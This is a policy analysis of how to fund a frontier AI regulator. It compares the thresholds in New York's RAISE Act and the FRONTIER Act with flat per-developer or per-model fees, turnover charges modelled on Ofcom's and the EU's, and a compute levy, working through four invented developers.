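| Developer | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's 2025 suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sells access to its models | Pays | Pays, very large tier | Covered |
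| B: conglomerate | Pays | Pays, almost certainly in the very large tier | Covered |
| C: no product | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Covered, through spending |
| D: small, publishes its weights | Pays | Probably pays, large tier | Covered, through revenue |

Developer C spends about $2.7 billion on training in the year, and its total compute is twelve times the threshold for a single model. It would be a "frontier developer" under both laws and would have to report serious incidents. But it has no revenue, so it would not have to register or pay.

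Once C started selling, it would probably lose its exemption sooner under the FRONTIER Act than under New York's law. The FRONTIER Act's revenue condition is equivalent to less than $17 million a year, and officials would check it on the first day of each month. C would probably meet it soon after launching a product and would then have 90 days to register. Under New York's law, C would become liable only in the calendar year after its revenue passed $500 million. The federal sponsors' June draft was closer to New York's law. According to Hendrix, it covered companies with a frontier model and at least $500 million of annual revenue.

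Developer D's revenue of $600 million is only just above New York's limit, so one bad year would put it below. It spends about $675 million on training in the year, so three years of training, experiments and salaries should bring it above the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion. On their 2025 accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai would both fall below New York's revenue limit and probably below the FRONTIER Act's spending limit too.

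For Developer B, the result may depend on which companies count as affiliates. New York's definition includes companies that control one another "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control through an intermediary, so read literally it could leave out a parent that owns its AI laboratory directly, although that is probably a drafting slip. The difference might not matter for B, because its AI business alone earns $10 billion a year.

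The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful AI systems, also sets two conditions that must both be met. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), training the system must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

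Both conditions differ from New York's. At the earlier estimate, $100 million buys roughly 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of the 10^26 threshold. That figure will rise as computing gets cheaper, while a threshold written in FLOP stays fixed. The revenue condition counts only the system's own revenue, so Developer B's advertising income would not count, and Developer D would not meet the condition if its revenue came from several models.

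An "and" test is useful because it exempts retailers and banks that have large revenues but train no frontier models, as well as start-ups that could not afford the paperwork. Affordability is hardly a reason to exempt C, which could easily pay a $100,000 registration fee or even a $1 million share of a regulator's budget.

To collect anything from C, a government would need both a test that C can meet without revenue and a charge based on something other than revenue. If New York divided its costs among developers according to their compute, C would still pay nothing because the revenue condition excludes it, and the other developers would pay its share. If a law used an "or" test and then charged a percentage of revenue, C would have to register but would owe nothing.

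## How does a flat fee work, and who bears it?

Developer C, the invented laboratory with no revenue, would pay nothing under New York's law or the FRONTIER Act, but it would have to pay a flat fee. The regulator would not need to see C's accounts, and would only need to know that C's compute is above the threshold.

### Four versions of the fee

The simplest flat fee is a yearly charge per developer. To recover $100 million from the four hypothetical developers, the regulator charges each of them $25 million, however many models it trains.

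A government could instead charge for each model. Suppose that in one year A trains four models above the threshold, B trains three, C trains one and D trains two. Each of the ten permits then costs $10 million, so D pays twice as much as C even though C uses four times as much compute.

A fee per training run is due when the run starts, so developers would pay even for runs that fail and models they never release. The government would also need a rule for whether a run that breaks down and restarts a week later counts as a new run.

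In the last version, the government sets a few bands of compute and charges every developer within a band the same amount. With a single line at 10^27 FLOP a year, A, B and C could pay $30 million each and D $10 million. The government needs only a rough count of each developer's compute, because an error changes the fee only near a line. But the fee jumps by $20 million at the line, roughly the cost of training for another 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer planning to go slightly over would probably use less compute to stay under it.

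| Developer | Models in the year (invented) | Per developer | Per model | Two size bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sells access to its models | 4 | $25 million | $40 million | $30 million |
| B: conglomerate | 3 | $25 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| C: no product | 1 | $25 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| D: small, publishes its weights | 2 | $25 million | $20 million | $10 million |

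### Who bears four equal shares

A $25 million fee is 0.05% of A's revenue, about 4% of D's, and about 0.006% of B's group revenue, or 0.25% of what B earns from AI. C has no revenue, so its investors would have to pay.

The differences are smaller relative to training costs, but they are in the same direction. At the earlier estimate of $225 million per 10^26 FLOP, the fee adds about 0.2% to A's training costs, 0.9% to C's and 3.7% to D's.

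At first, each developer's owners bear the cost of a flat fee. A developer sets its prices by what customers will pay and what each extra customer costs to serve. The fee changes neither, so the developer has no reason to charge more. Customers might pay later if the fee drives out or deters competitors and the remaining companies can then raise their prices.

The remaining companies would also have to cover any departing company's share of the budget. If D gave up its permit, A, B and C would owe $33.3 million each.

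### What a flat fee makes easier

With a flat fee, the regulator doesn't have to audit revenue or read training logs, except to establish which models are above the threshold. Outsiders often can't tell. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of New York's threshold. For models near the threshold, the regulator would therefore need the developer's own figure, but that figure would only have to be accurate enough to determine whether the model is above or below.

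A yearly fee doesn't make further training more expensive, so it suits a government that only wants to fund its regulator. A per-model fee is less neutral because it gives a developer a reason to train fewer, larger models.

Developers can also plan for a fee if they know the amount in advance. How far in advance depends on how the regulator sets the fee, and two American regulators set theirs differently.

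### Drug reviews and nuclear reactors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges companies a fee when they apply to sell a new prescription drug and a yearly "programme fee" once it has approved the drug. For the year that began in October 2026, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, an application that needs clinical data costs $4,600,753 and one that doesn't costs half as much. The programme fee is $416,857 per product, with at most five for any one approved application. The FDA must set the amounts so that application fees bring in 20% of the revenue and programme fees 80%.

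The FDA sets its rates by dividing the money it needs by the number of payers it expects. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, reports that the programme's base revenue rose by almost 6% to about $1.5 billion, while the application fee fell by 1.7% and the programme fee by 5.7%. The fees presumably fell because the FDA expects more applications and products to share the cost.

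The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must recover nearly all of its budget through fees, apart from some activities that Congress has excluded. For fiscal year 2026 that meant $818.8 million, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Each of the 95 operating power reactors pays the same annual fee of $5,554,000, plus $325,000 towards regulating spent fuel and decommissioning. Only small modular reactors have a sliding fee, and none is operating yet.

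The NRC also bills by the hour for reviewing applications and inspecting plants. The standard rate is $337. Companies applying to build advanced reactors pay $154 for certain work, a rate that covers the salaries of the reactor staff but not managers, offices and support. These service fees bring in about 23% of the total and annual fees the other 77%, close to the FDA's split.

The fee is steadier when there are more payers. When the Palisades plant returned to service, the number of reactors sharing the bill rose from 94 to 95, which lowered each one's annual fee by about 1%. If a fourth AI developer joined three others, each one's fee would fall by a quarter.

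The NRC published its final 2026 fees in June and they took effect in August, with about six weeks of the fiscal year left. Reactor owners already knew roughly what they would pay, because the agency's earlier budget estimate of $5.54 million was within 0.3% of the final figure. A statute also limits the annual fee, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, now about $6.5 million. New York's RAISE Act sets no such limit on developers' fees.

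### Does a larger model cost more to review?

Supporters of a flat fee can argue that reviewing a permit application takes about the same work whatever the size of the model. Drug and reactor fees partly support this argument. The agencies that charge them don't set fees in proportion to size, but they do treat some reviews as much more work than others.

The FDA's half-price application is weak evidence of this, because the half is a fixed rule and not a measure of staff hours. The NRC's hourly billing is better evidence. Its forecast of service fees for 2026 fell partly because it had finished reviewing a design by NuScale, a company that makes small reactors, and partly because staff had found quicker ways to handle licence renewals. An unfamiliar small design can take more work than a routine request from a large plant.

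AI reviews would probably follow a similar pattern. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Before training, a developer gets an authorisation that covers its security measures and its estimates of how the model's abilities will progress. During training, the regulator lists requirements and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. Afterwards, the regulator checks the results. The work grows with the number of requirements and the difficulty of testing each one, and neither doubles when compute does.

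Compute can also mislead a regulator about how much review a model needs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4.5 used more compute than the stronger GPT-5 for pretraining, the long initial run on large amounts of data. A regulator that assumed review work rises with compute would therefore have set aside less time for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

The NRC charges a flat fee for licences that are fairly alike, such as those for using radioactive materials. The fee is the average staff hours multiplied by the hourly rate, and the NRC updates the averages every two years from five years of records. An AI regulator could do the same after a few years, with one fee for a model that resembles earlier ones and a higher fee for a model with unfamiliar abilities. The regulator would have to decide which fee applies, and developers would argue for the lower one.

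These differences matter less if reviews are a small part of the budget. At the NRC's standard of 1,481 productive hours a year, five specialists working for six months would spend about 3,700 hours on a model. At $337 an hour, that comes to about $1.25 million, so ten such reviews would use $12.5 million of the invented regulator's $100 million budget. Most of the rest would pay for work that no single application causes, such as developing tests and following up incidents. We can't work out a developer's fair share of that cost from its size or number of models.

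### Small entrants and waivers

The cheapest model that needs a permit under a 10^26 threshold costs about $225 million to train. A $25 million fee adds 11% to that. A developer that trains 50 times as much pays the same fee, which is a far smaller share of its costs. The fee is therefore most likely to stop a developer that can barely afford a first run.

The size of the regulator's budget matters more here than the choice of a flat fee. In the earlier example of a New York office with twenty officials, five developers would each pay $1 million. That is less than half a percent of the $225 million cost of the smallest qualifying run, so few developers would abandon a run because of the fee.

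To deal with the problem, the FDA can waive a fee if the applicant is a small business submitting its first application, if the fee would significantly hinder innovation because the applicant has limited resources, or if public health requires it. Drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt from the application fee. The FDA refunds 75% of the fee if it refuses to file an application or if the company withdraws the application before filing.

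A waiver for AI would need a careful definition of "small". If it meant few employees, C might qualify despite spending $2.7 billion on training. If it meant low revenue, as in New York's law, C would qualify. The FDA's wording about limited resources comes closest to the real concern, but applying it would mean examining a developer's finances, which a flat fee was supposed to avoid.

Someone must also cover the revenue lost to a waiver. The NRC charges small companies less and subtracts the $10.4 million difference from the total it must recover in fees, so taxpayers pay it. Without a similar rule in an AI law, a waiver for D would raise the bills of A, B and C to $33.3 million each, as if D had left.

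### What counts as a new model?

Per-model fees depend on what counts as a separate model, which developers can influence. AI companies usually adapt a model after pretraining (post-training), release it in several versions and update it for months.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts one model for each new training run. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Epoch AI chose this rule partly because the many post-trained versions are hard to track, and it acknowledges that some of them are significant in their own right.

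Basing a fee on this rule would reward developers for extending old models. Transformer reports that companies have been putting their compute into improving models they have already pretrained, and that the cost is becoming comparable to that of pretraining. A developer could then spend about as much on an extension as on a new model without paying a second fee.

The effect on other developers could be large. Suppose A registered its four models as versions of one. The regulator would then have only seven permits to charge for and would have to raise the fee from $10 million to $14.3 million. A's bill would fall from $40 million to $14.3 million, while D's would rise from $20 million to $28.6 million, twice as much as A's.

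Counting every release as a new model has the opposite fault, because a developer would pay again for a minor correction. California and New York count fine-tuning and other modifications towards a model's total compute, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains, but that doesn't settle whether the modified version is a second model. If the fee depended only on total compute, a company that spent a few thousand dollars adapting one of D's published models could owe $10 million.

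A government could require a new permit when later training adds more than a set share, say half, of the original compute. The regulator would have to check training logs to see when a developer had passed that share. The government could instead require a new permit when changes make the model riskier. That fits the purpose of a permit better, but the regulator would have to judge risk rather than measure compute.

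The FDA's approach makes it matter less whether a product counts as new. A supplement to an approved application doesn't count as a new application, so a company can extend an old drug without paying the large application fee again. But the FDA collects most of its revenue from yearly fees on products already on the market, and each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to five. An AI regulator could likewise charge little for a new model and more for each year that a developer keeps a version in service.

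With a yearly fee per developer, the government would not have to define what counts as a model, but two laboratories could train their models through a jointly owned company and split a single fee. A rule that treats companies under common control as one developer would not help, because the government would want to charge the two laboratories separately.

### How many models would share the bill?

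The number of models above a fixed threshold is likely to rise quickly, so a per-model fee set today would soon raise far too much unless each payer were charged far less. Kumar and Manning forecast that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They allocated a share of it to training released models and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, repeating the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

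The table applies their median forecast for 10^26 FLOP to the invented regulator. The yearly figures for new models are approximate because they are differences between medians.

| Year | Models above 10^26 FLOP by year-end | New in the year | Receipts if each new model pays $10 million | Fee per new model that raises $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | $70 million | $14.3 million |
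| 2026 | 24 | 17 | $170 million | $5.9 million |
| 2027 | 47 | 23 | $230 million | $4.3 million |
| 2028 | 81 | 34 | $340 million | $2.9 million |

If the fee were fixed, the regulator would be short of money in 2025 and collect more than three times its budget by 2028, whereas a fixed budget would let the fee fall by four fifths. The budget would probably rise, though, because more models mean more reviews. The forecast is also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 12 to 38 models for the end of 2026 alone.

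Counts from 2025 suggest that the forecast was about right for smaller models and perhaps too high for the largest. Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, about halfway between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Only two models on the list are above 10^26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 is a speculative estimate. Grok 4, released later, brings the total to three, the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range of 3 to 11 for the end of 2025. The true number could be higher, because Epoch AI gives no compute figure for eight of the 33 models and the list doesn't cover the second half of the year.

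There is a similar gap at 10^27 FLOP. The median forecast has two models above that threshold by the end of 2026, but the largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, at about half that size. A shortage of chips may explain part of the gap. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that a 10^27 run in 2025 would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and did not expect one until 2027. Epoch AI's own forecast for 10^26 was slightly higher than Kumar and Manning's, at about 30 models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

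Legislators can also change the number of payers by moving the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California reviews its definitions every year partly because more models could cross the threshold over time. Where a fee exists, moving the threshold also changes the price. Raising it from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would cut Kumar and Manning's median estimate for 2028 from 81 models to 27. If the models above the threshold split a $100 million budget equally, the fee for each would rise from $1.2 million to $3.7 million.

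A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of models needing a permit steadier. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year, at the median, to come within a factor of ten of the largest model to date. A flat fee that covered a $100 million budget would then stay at about $6.7 million per model. A developer planning two years ahead could predict the fee fairly well, but not whether its model would be above the threshold.

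There are far fewer developers than models. In practice, New York's law covers only a handful of companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. If five developers shared the $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million whether together they trained 17 new models or 34. If the extra models required a bigger regulator, the same five would pay for it, including any that had trained nothing new that year.

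## How does a turnover charge work, and which revenue counts?

Under a flat fee, Developers A and D pay the same amount, although A earns more than eighty times as much as D. Under a turnover charge, both pay the same percentage of revenue, but their bills depend heavily on which revenue the regulator counts.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began charging internet companies this way in 2026 and had to make most of the choices an AI regulator would face.

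### Britain's online safety fee

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes social networks, search engines and pornography sites protect their users from illegal and harmful material. Parliament wanted those companies to pay for the regulator, Ofcom. The Act told Ofcom to base its fees on each provider's "qualifying worldwide revenue" but, as Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025) explains, did not define the term, so Ofcom wrote the definition.

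Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) sets out the calculation. A provider owes a fee if its qualifying revenue was at least £250 million, unless it earned less than £10 million of that from UK users. Ofcom divides its online safety costs by the total qualifying revenue of all providers that owe a fee, then charges each provider that percentage of its qualifying revenue. Total fees must not exceed Ofcom's costs, and any surplus or shortfall carries over to the next year. Ofcom indicated in advance that the rate would be 0.02% to 0.03%, according to Mondaq's *Paying The Price Of Online Safety*, so a provider with £1 billion of qualifying revenue could expect to pay £200,000 to £300,000.

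Ofcom needs every provider's revenue to work out the rate, so each provider sends in its own figure, with evidence and a senior manager's declaration that it is accurate. Ofcom also expects a spreadsheet, a commentary and an explanation of any difference from the published accounts. More than 40 providers sent in figures for the first year, and Ofcom used its legal powers to demand more information from some of them. It issued the first invoices in October 2026, halfway through the year they covered, and expects to send later ones each April.

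A few companies pay most of the total. In its response to Ofcom's consultation on the scheme, Google cited Ofcom's estimate that the five largest providers had about 90% of all qualifying revenue.

The Act already applies to at least one frontier developer. MLex's *Meta, Google, OpenAI face UK categorization with extra online safety requirements* names OpenAI among the companies with services on a list that Ofcom published in July 2026. Being on the list brings extra duties, but whether a company owes the fee depends on its revenue.

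### The whole group or only its AI products

The choice between group revenue and AI revenue matters more than any other for Developer B, the invented conglomerate. The table splits the same $100 million budget by each measure.

| Developer | Group revenue | Bill at 0.022% | AI revenue | Bill at 0.165% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sells access to its models | $50 billion | $11.1 million | $50 billion | $82.5 million |
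| B: conglomerate | $400 billion | $88.8 million | $10 billion | $16.5 million |
| C: no product | None | $0 | None | $0 |
| D: small, publishes its weights | $0.6 billion | $0.1 million | $0.6 billion | $1.0 million |

Switching from group revenue to AI revenue cuts B's bill by about $72 million and adds nearly all of that to A's. A legislator who wants the richest company to pay most would choose group revenue. But B's bill would then depend mainly on its advertising sales, which have little to do with how many models it trains or how closely the regulator has to examine them.

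Group revenue is one figure from the audited accounts. Calculating AI revenue means splitting B's sales, and Ofcom's rules show how hard that is. A provider counts only revenue connected with the regulated parts of its services and divides mixed revenue on a "just and reasonable" basis, which can be usage, advertising income or cost, according to Mondaq. Ofcom also asks whether the company would have earned the money without the regulated part, so some revenue from an unregulated service can count too.

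Suppose B sells office software for $25 a month. It adds an AI assistant, raises the price to $30 and also sells the assistant separately for $20. B could count the $5 price rise as the AI revenue from each subscription. Splitting the $30 by usage gives $3 if subscribers spend a tenth of their time with the assistant. Splitting it in proportion to the two separate prices, $25 and $20, gives about $13. With 20 million subscribers, B could defend reporting anywhere from $0.7 billion to $3.2 billion of AI revenue a year.

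Google warned Ofcom about this kind of variation, arguing that providers that read the definition broadly would pay too much and those that read it narrowly would pay too little. Ofcom doesn't prescribe a method, but it expects a provider to explain why it chose one over the others.

### Worldwide or domestic sales

Ofcom counts revenue from every country. According to a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), its reasons are that online services are global, that worldwide figures treat providers fairly, and that the Act covers any service with links to the UK, wherever the company is. Ofcom also argued that many providers don't keep separate accounts for UK users.

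Google wanted Ofcom to count only UK revenue. It said that under a worldwide base, a provider earning £800 million globally but only £11 million in the UK would pay a fee, while one earning £240 million, all of it in the UK, would pay nothing. At Ofcom's indicated rates, the global provider would owe £160,000 to £240,000, up to 2.2% of its UK revenue. Google added that the EU already charges for supervising services to European users, so a UK fee on the revenue from those users would make companies pay twice. Ofcom had accepted that a worldwide base might discourage global companies from entering the UK, and relied on the £10 million exemption to limit the problem.

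Google's argument is weaker for a permit to train AI models. The Online Safety Act protects people in the UK, so UK revenue is a plausible measure of how much there is to protect. But a regulator that examines a model during training does the same work wherever the customers live. If the charge counted only domestic sales, a developer that trained its models in the country and sold them abroad would pay almost nothing for that work.

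Double charging would still be a problem if several governments counted worldwide revenue, because each would bill A on the same $50 billion. If every government only recovered its costs, developers' total charges could not exceed the regulators' combined budgets. That limit would not apply if governments used the charge to raise general revenue.

### Which year

A company's accounts for a year appear only after the year has ended, so a turnover charge usually relies on old figures. Ofcom's are older than most, since it used 2024 revenue for the charging year that began in April 2026. The delay matters little for a company whose sales change slowly, but it matters more for AI developers, whose sales change quickly.

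Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two payers of a charge split in proportion to revenue. In 2025 their revenues were $13 billion and $4.5 billion, so OpenAI would pay 74%. In the third quarter of 2026 their revenues were $10 billion and $17 billion, so OpenAI would pay 37%. A regulator using 2025 revenue at the end of 2026 would charge OpenAI more than Anthropic, even though Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was higher.

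Using old figures also delays the first payment. Under Ofcom's timetable, a laboratory that made its first sale in January 2026 would receive its first invoice in April 2028. A regulator could shorten the delay by sending provisional bills based on quarterly accounts and correcting them after the audit. Developers that don't publish quarterly accounts would have to prepare them for the regulator.

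### Gross or net of partners' shares

AI developers sell much of the access to their models through cloud companies, which keep part of the money. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs if it reports gross, or $80 of revenue if it reports net. Its profit is the same either way. Accounting standards determine which method applies, depending partly on whether the buyer is the developer's customer or the cloud company's.

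Counting partners' sales in full can greatly increase a developer's reported revenue. News outlets widely reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that this figure included partners' sales in full, as Anthropic's does. OpenAI's usual method gave about $50 billion, so the change of method alone added about 40%.

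If A's revenue were $70 billion gross instead of $50 billion net, the split by AI revenue would change as follows:

| Developer | A reports net | A reports gross |
|---|---|---|
| A | $82.5 million | $86.8 million |
| B | $16.5 million | $12.4 million |
| D | $1.0 million | $0.7 million |

A's bill rises by only 5%, because A was already paying most of the budget, while B's falls by a quarter. Under a tax with a fixed rate of 0.165%, A would owe 40% more, or $115.5 million. Developers would therefore dispute the choice between gross and net revenue more strongly under a fixed-rate tax than under cost recovery.

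Ofcom tells each provider to follow its own financial statements and forbids it to deduct anything it normally reports as a cost. This makes the revenue figure easy to check, but two developers with identical customers and profits could owe different amounts if one reports gross revenue and the other reports net. An AI regulator could make every developer report gross revenue, but developers would then need sales figures from their partners, and the regulator might count some money twice. For example, if company B's cloud service sold company A's models, A would report the full price and B might also report its commission as AI revenue.

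### Where the charge starts

In a letter to Ofcom, *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, the UK technology secretary accepted Ofcom's proposed threshold of £250 million (Kendall, 2025). A provider that reaches the threshold pays on all its qualifying revenue, so its bill jumps from nothing to between £50,000 and £75,000.

The jump would be larger for AI because far fewer companies would share the cost. With a threshold of $500 million, as in New York's law, a developer that just reached it would owe about $825,000 at the 0.165% rate. The regulator could remove the jump by charging only on AI revenue above $500 million. D would then pay about $170,000 instead of $1 million. The charges for A and B would change little, to $83.8 million and $16.1 million.

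### Ways to report less revenue

B could reduce its reported AI revenue by bundling. If it stopped selling $5 billion worth of AI products separately, included them in its office software and reported the income as software sales, its bill would fall from $16.5 million to $9 million, and A's would rise from $82.5 million to $89.9 million. A would have good reason to complain to the regulator, although it couldn't see B's accounts.

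Faivre and Cen suggest relying on how companies describe their own products, since many want to advertise that they sell AI. If B promoted the assistant as the reason to subscribe, the regulator could treat the subscription as an AI product. This works less well for a search engine that uses a language model to rank results without saying so. Faivre and Cen also discuss requiring a company to put its AI activities into a separate subsidiary with its own accounts. But B would decide how much its search division paid the subsidiary for the model, so it could reduce its AI revenue by setting a low price.

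Companies could use the same method across borders. Suppose A's laboratory licensed its models to a sister company abroad for $1 billion, and the sister company sold access to them for $10 billion. A charge on only the permit holder's own revenue would miss 90% of those sales. Ofcom closes this gap by counting revenue that other companies in the group receive from regulated services, according to Mondaq.

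Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider a related trick, in which a developer spreads its research spending over several companies to keep each below a threshold. They point out that American courts and regulators already look past such arrangements, for example by treating banks under common control as one. They also expect attempts to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. The same reasoning applies to a developer that spreads its revenue over several companies.

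At low rates, a company gains little by splitting itself up. Google complained that Ofcom adds together the revenue of all a provider's services, and thought this might encourage complicated corporate structures. A provider with one service earning £251 million and another earning £20 million pays on £271 million, whereas two separate companies would pay on only £251 million. But at 0.02%, the rate in Google's example, the split would save £4,000 a year.

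Internal use is harder to charge for because there may be no sale to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. Its accounts might record the profits as investment gains, which a definition of revenue limited to sales of AI services would miss. A definition broad enough to include them would also have to cover a bank that trades with software it bought, unless there were a reason to treat the bank differently.

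### The case for revenue

Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford regulation. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that a company with large sales can hire lawyers and auditors, while a start-up has to take the money from product development. They wrote for the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups and would benefit from revenue-based thresholds. They were discussing which companies should have to comply with AI laws, but ability to pay matters at least as much for a permit charge.

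Their other argument is that costs are hard to assign when several companies build a model in turn. If one company spends $40 million on pretraining and another spends $10 million adapting the result, it is unclear what counts as the adapted model's cost. Using revenue largely avoids this problem, because each company's accounts show what it earned, regardless of who trained the original model.

A turnover charge also helps start-ups, even if it has no threshold. At 0.165%, a company with $5 million of revenue would owe $8,250, compared with $25 million under the equal flat fee.

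Appenzeller and Perault concede that high revenue can make an AI start-up seem able to afford more than it can, because training costs so much. They therefore suggest very high thresholds, such as a $550 billion cutoff in a congressional competition bill, and note a Texas proposal that used $100 billion. Either would be a mistake for a permit charge. The $100 billion threshold would exempt A, which trains on more compute than B does, and leave B to pay the regulator's entire budget. The $550 billion threshold would exempt all four developers.

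Ball and Ramakrishnan also prefer to regulate companies instead of individual models. They think the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do and is easier for legislators without technical training to follow. But their illustrative test is based on spending rather than turnover. It would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Developer C, with its $2.7 billion of training, would meet that test.

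Ofcom's follow-up demands suggest that the usual practical argument for a turnover charge, that auditors already check revenue, is much weaker when only part of a company's sales counts.

### Revenue or profit: the EU's supervisory fee

Revenue can be a poor measure of ability to pay when a company is losing money. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. Some companies asked Ofcom to use profit instead, according to Pinsent Masons (2025). The EU's Digital Services Act partly uses profit.

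That Act lets the European Commission charge the largest online platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for the cost of supervising them. As Pinsent Masons describes it, the Commission splits the cost among the companies according to their user numbers and caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit. A company that made a loss the year before therefore pays nothing, however many users it has, and the others cover its share. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took the Commission to court in 2024, arguing that some companies with many users paid nothing while others paid too much.

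An AI regulator that copied the cap might be unable to pay its staff. Suppose A, C and D make losses and B makes a profit of $100 billion. The cap would let the regulator collect $50 million from B and nothing from the others, which would cover half of its budget. B would need a profit of $200 billion for the regulator to collect its full budget.

Profit can also reflect events that have little to do with the business. Anthropic's $94 billion accounting charge in the first nine months of 2026 would have caused a large net loss even if its operations had made money. Under the EU's cap, that accounting charge alone would have reduced its fee to zero.

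Counting users might work for a chatbot with registered accounts. But many people use a developer's model through another company's product, and nobody knows how many people run a model after D publishes its weights.

The Commission has had trouble even counting the users of social networks. Companies estimate their user numbers in different ways, so the Commission developed a common method for the fees. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok. It ruled that the Commission should have set out the method in a delegated act, a general measure that the European Parliament and the member states can block, rather than in decisions addressed to individual companies.

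The Court didn't question the companies' basic duty to pay, and it left the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months so the Commission could correct the procedure. The Commission said the correction was a formal one and that it would adopt a delegated act, then issue new fee decisions.

New York's office could face a similar challenge if it set its formula for "pro rata shares" through the invoices. American administrative law differs from the EU's, but a formula adopted as a rule before the first bill would be easier to defend.

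### What revenue misses

Developer C pays nothing under either definition of revenue, so A, B and D would have to pay for the review of its model, and would go on paying if C never launched a product. The review would cost about $1.25 million on the earlier staffing estimate.

Revenue tracks some kinds of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses use every day. An attacker who found a way to manipulate it could cause damage across the economy, even if the model had no especially dangerous abilities. Sales are a rough measure of this danger because they reflect how many people depend on a system, but they are almost no guide to the risk of a model behaving dangerously during training or being stolen before its release.

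Google suggested to Ofcom that services which reduce their risk to "low" should pay less. An AI regulator could add a similar discount to a turnover charge, which would give developers a reason to make their models safer that a charge based on revenue alone doesn't. The regulator would have to rate every developer before calculating the bills, and each discount would raise what the others paid. C wouldn't benefit, because it has no bill to reduce.

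## How does a levy on compute work, and can the compute be measured?

Developer C, the laboratory with no product, pays nothing under a turnover charge but would owe $12 million under a compute levy. The regulator would need an accurate count of FLOP instead of developers' accounts.

### What each developer would pay

The four hypothetical developers use 10^28 FLOP in total, so a regulator that needs to raise $100 million charges $1 per 10^20 FLOP. A developer that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP pays a levy of $1 million.

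| Developer | Training compute | Compute levy | Equal flat fee | Charge on AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sells access to its models | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | $50 million | $25 million | $82.5 million |
| B: conglomerate | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP | $35 million | $25 million | $16.5 million |
| C: no product | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | $12 million | $25 million | $0 |
| D: small, publishes its weights | 0.3 × 10^27 FLOP | $3 million | $25 million | $1.0 million |

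A's bill is about 17 times D's, but it is only 0.1% of A's revenue, while D's bill is 0.5% of D's revenue. B pays about twice what it would under a charge on AI revenue, because its AI sales don't yet match the scale of its training.

### The levy as a share of compute costs

At the earlier estimate of $225 million per 10^26 FLOP, the levy adds about 0.4% to the cost of training. That estimate is based on a rental price of $2 an hour for an older chip, and prices vary a lot.

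Nvidia's B200, a newer data-centre chip, has a peak speed of roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second. At 35% utilisation it performs about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the levy is 2.5 cents an hour. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives a market price of $5.50 to $5.80 an hour for the B200 in August 2026, and the levy is about 0.45% of that. The cloud company Nebius has charged $8.50 since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices; Peers IREN, CRWV Jump*, which makes the levy 0.3% of its price.

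A company that owns its chips pays much less for them than one that rents. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost to a large cloud company at $1.73 an hour, and the levy would be 1.5% of that. The levy would therefore be a larger share of B's chip costs than of a renting laboratory's, although both would pay the same rate per FLOP.

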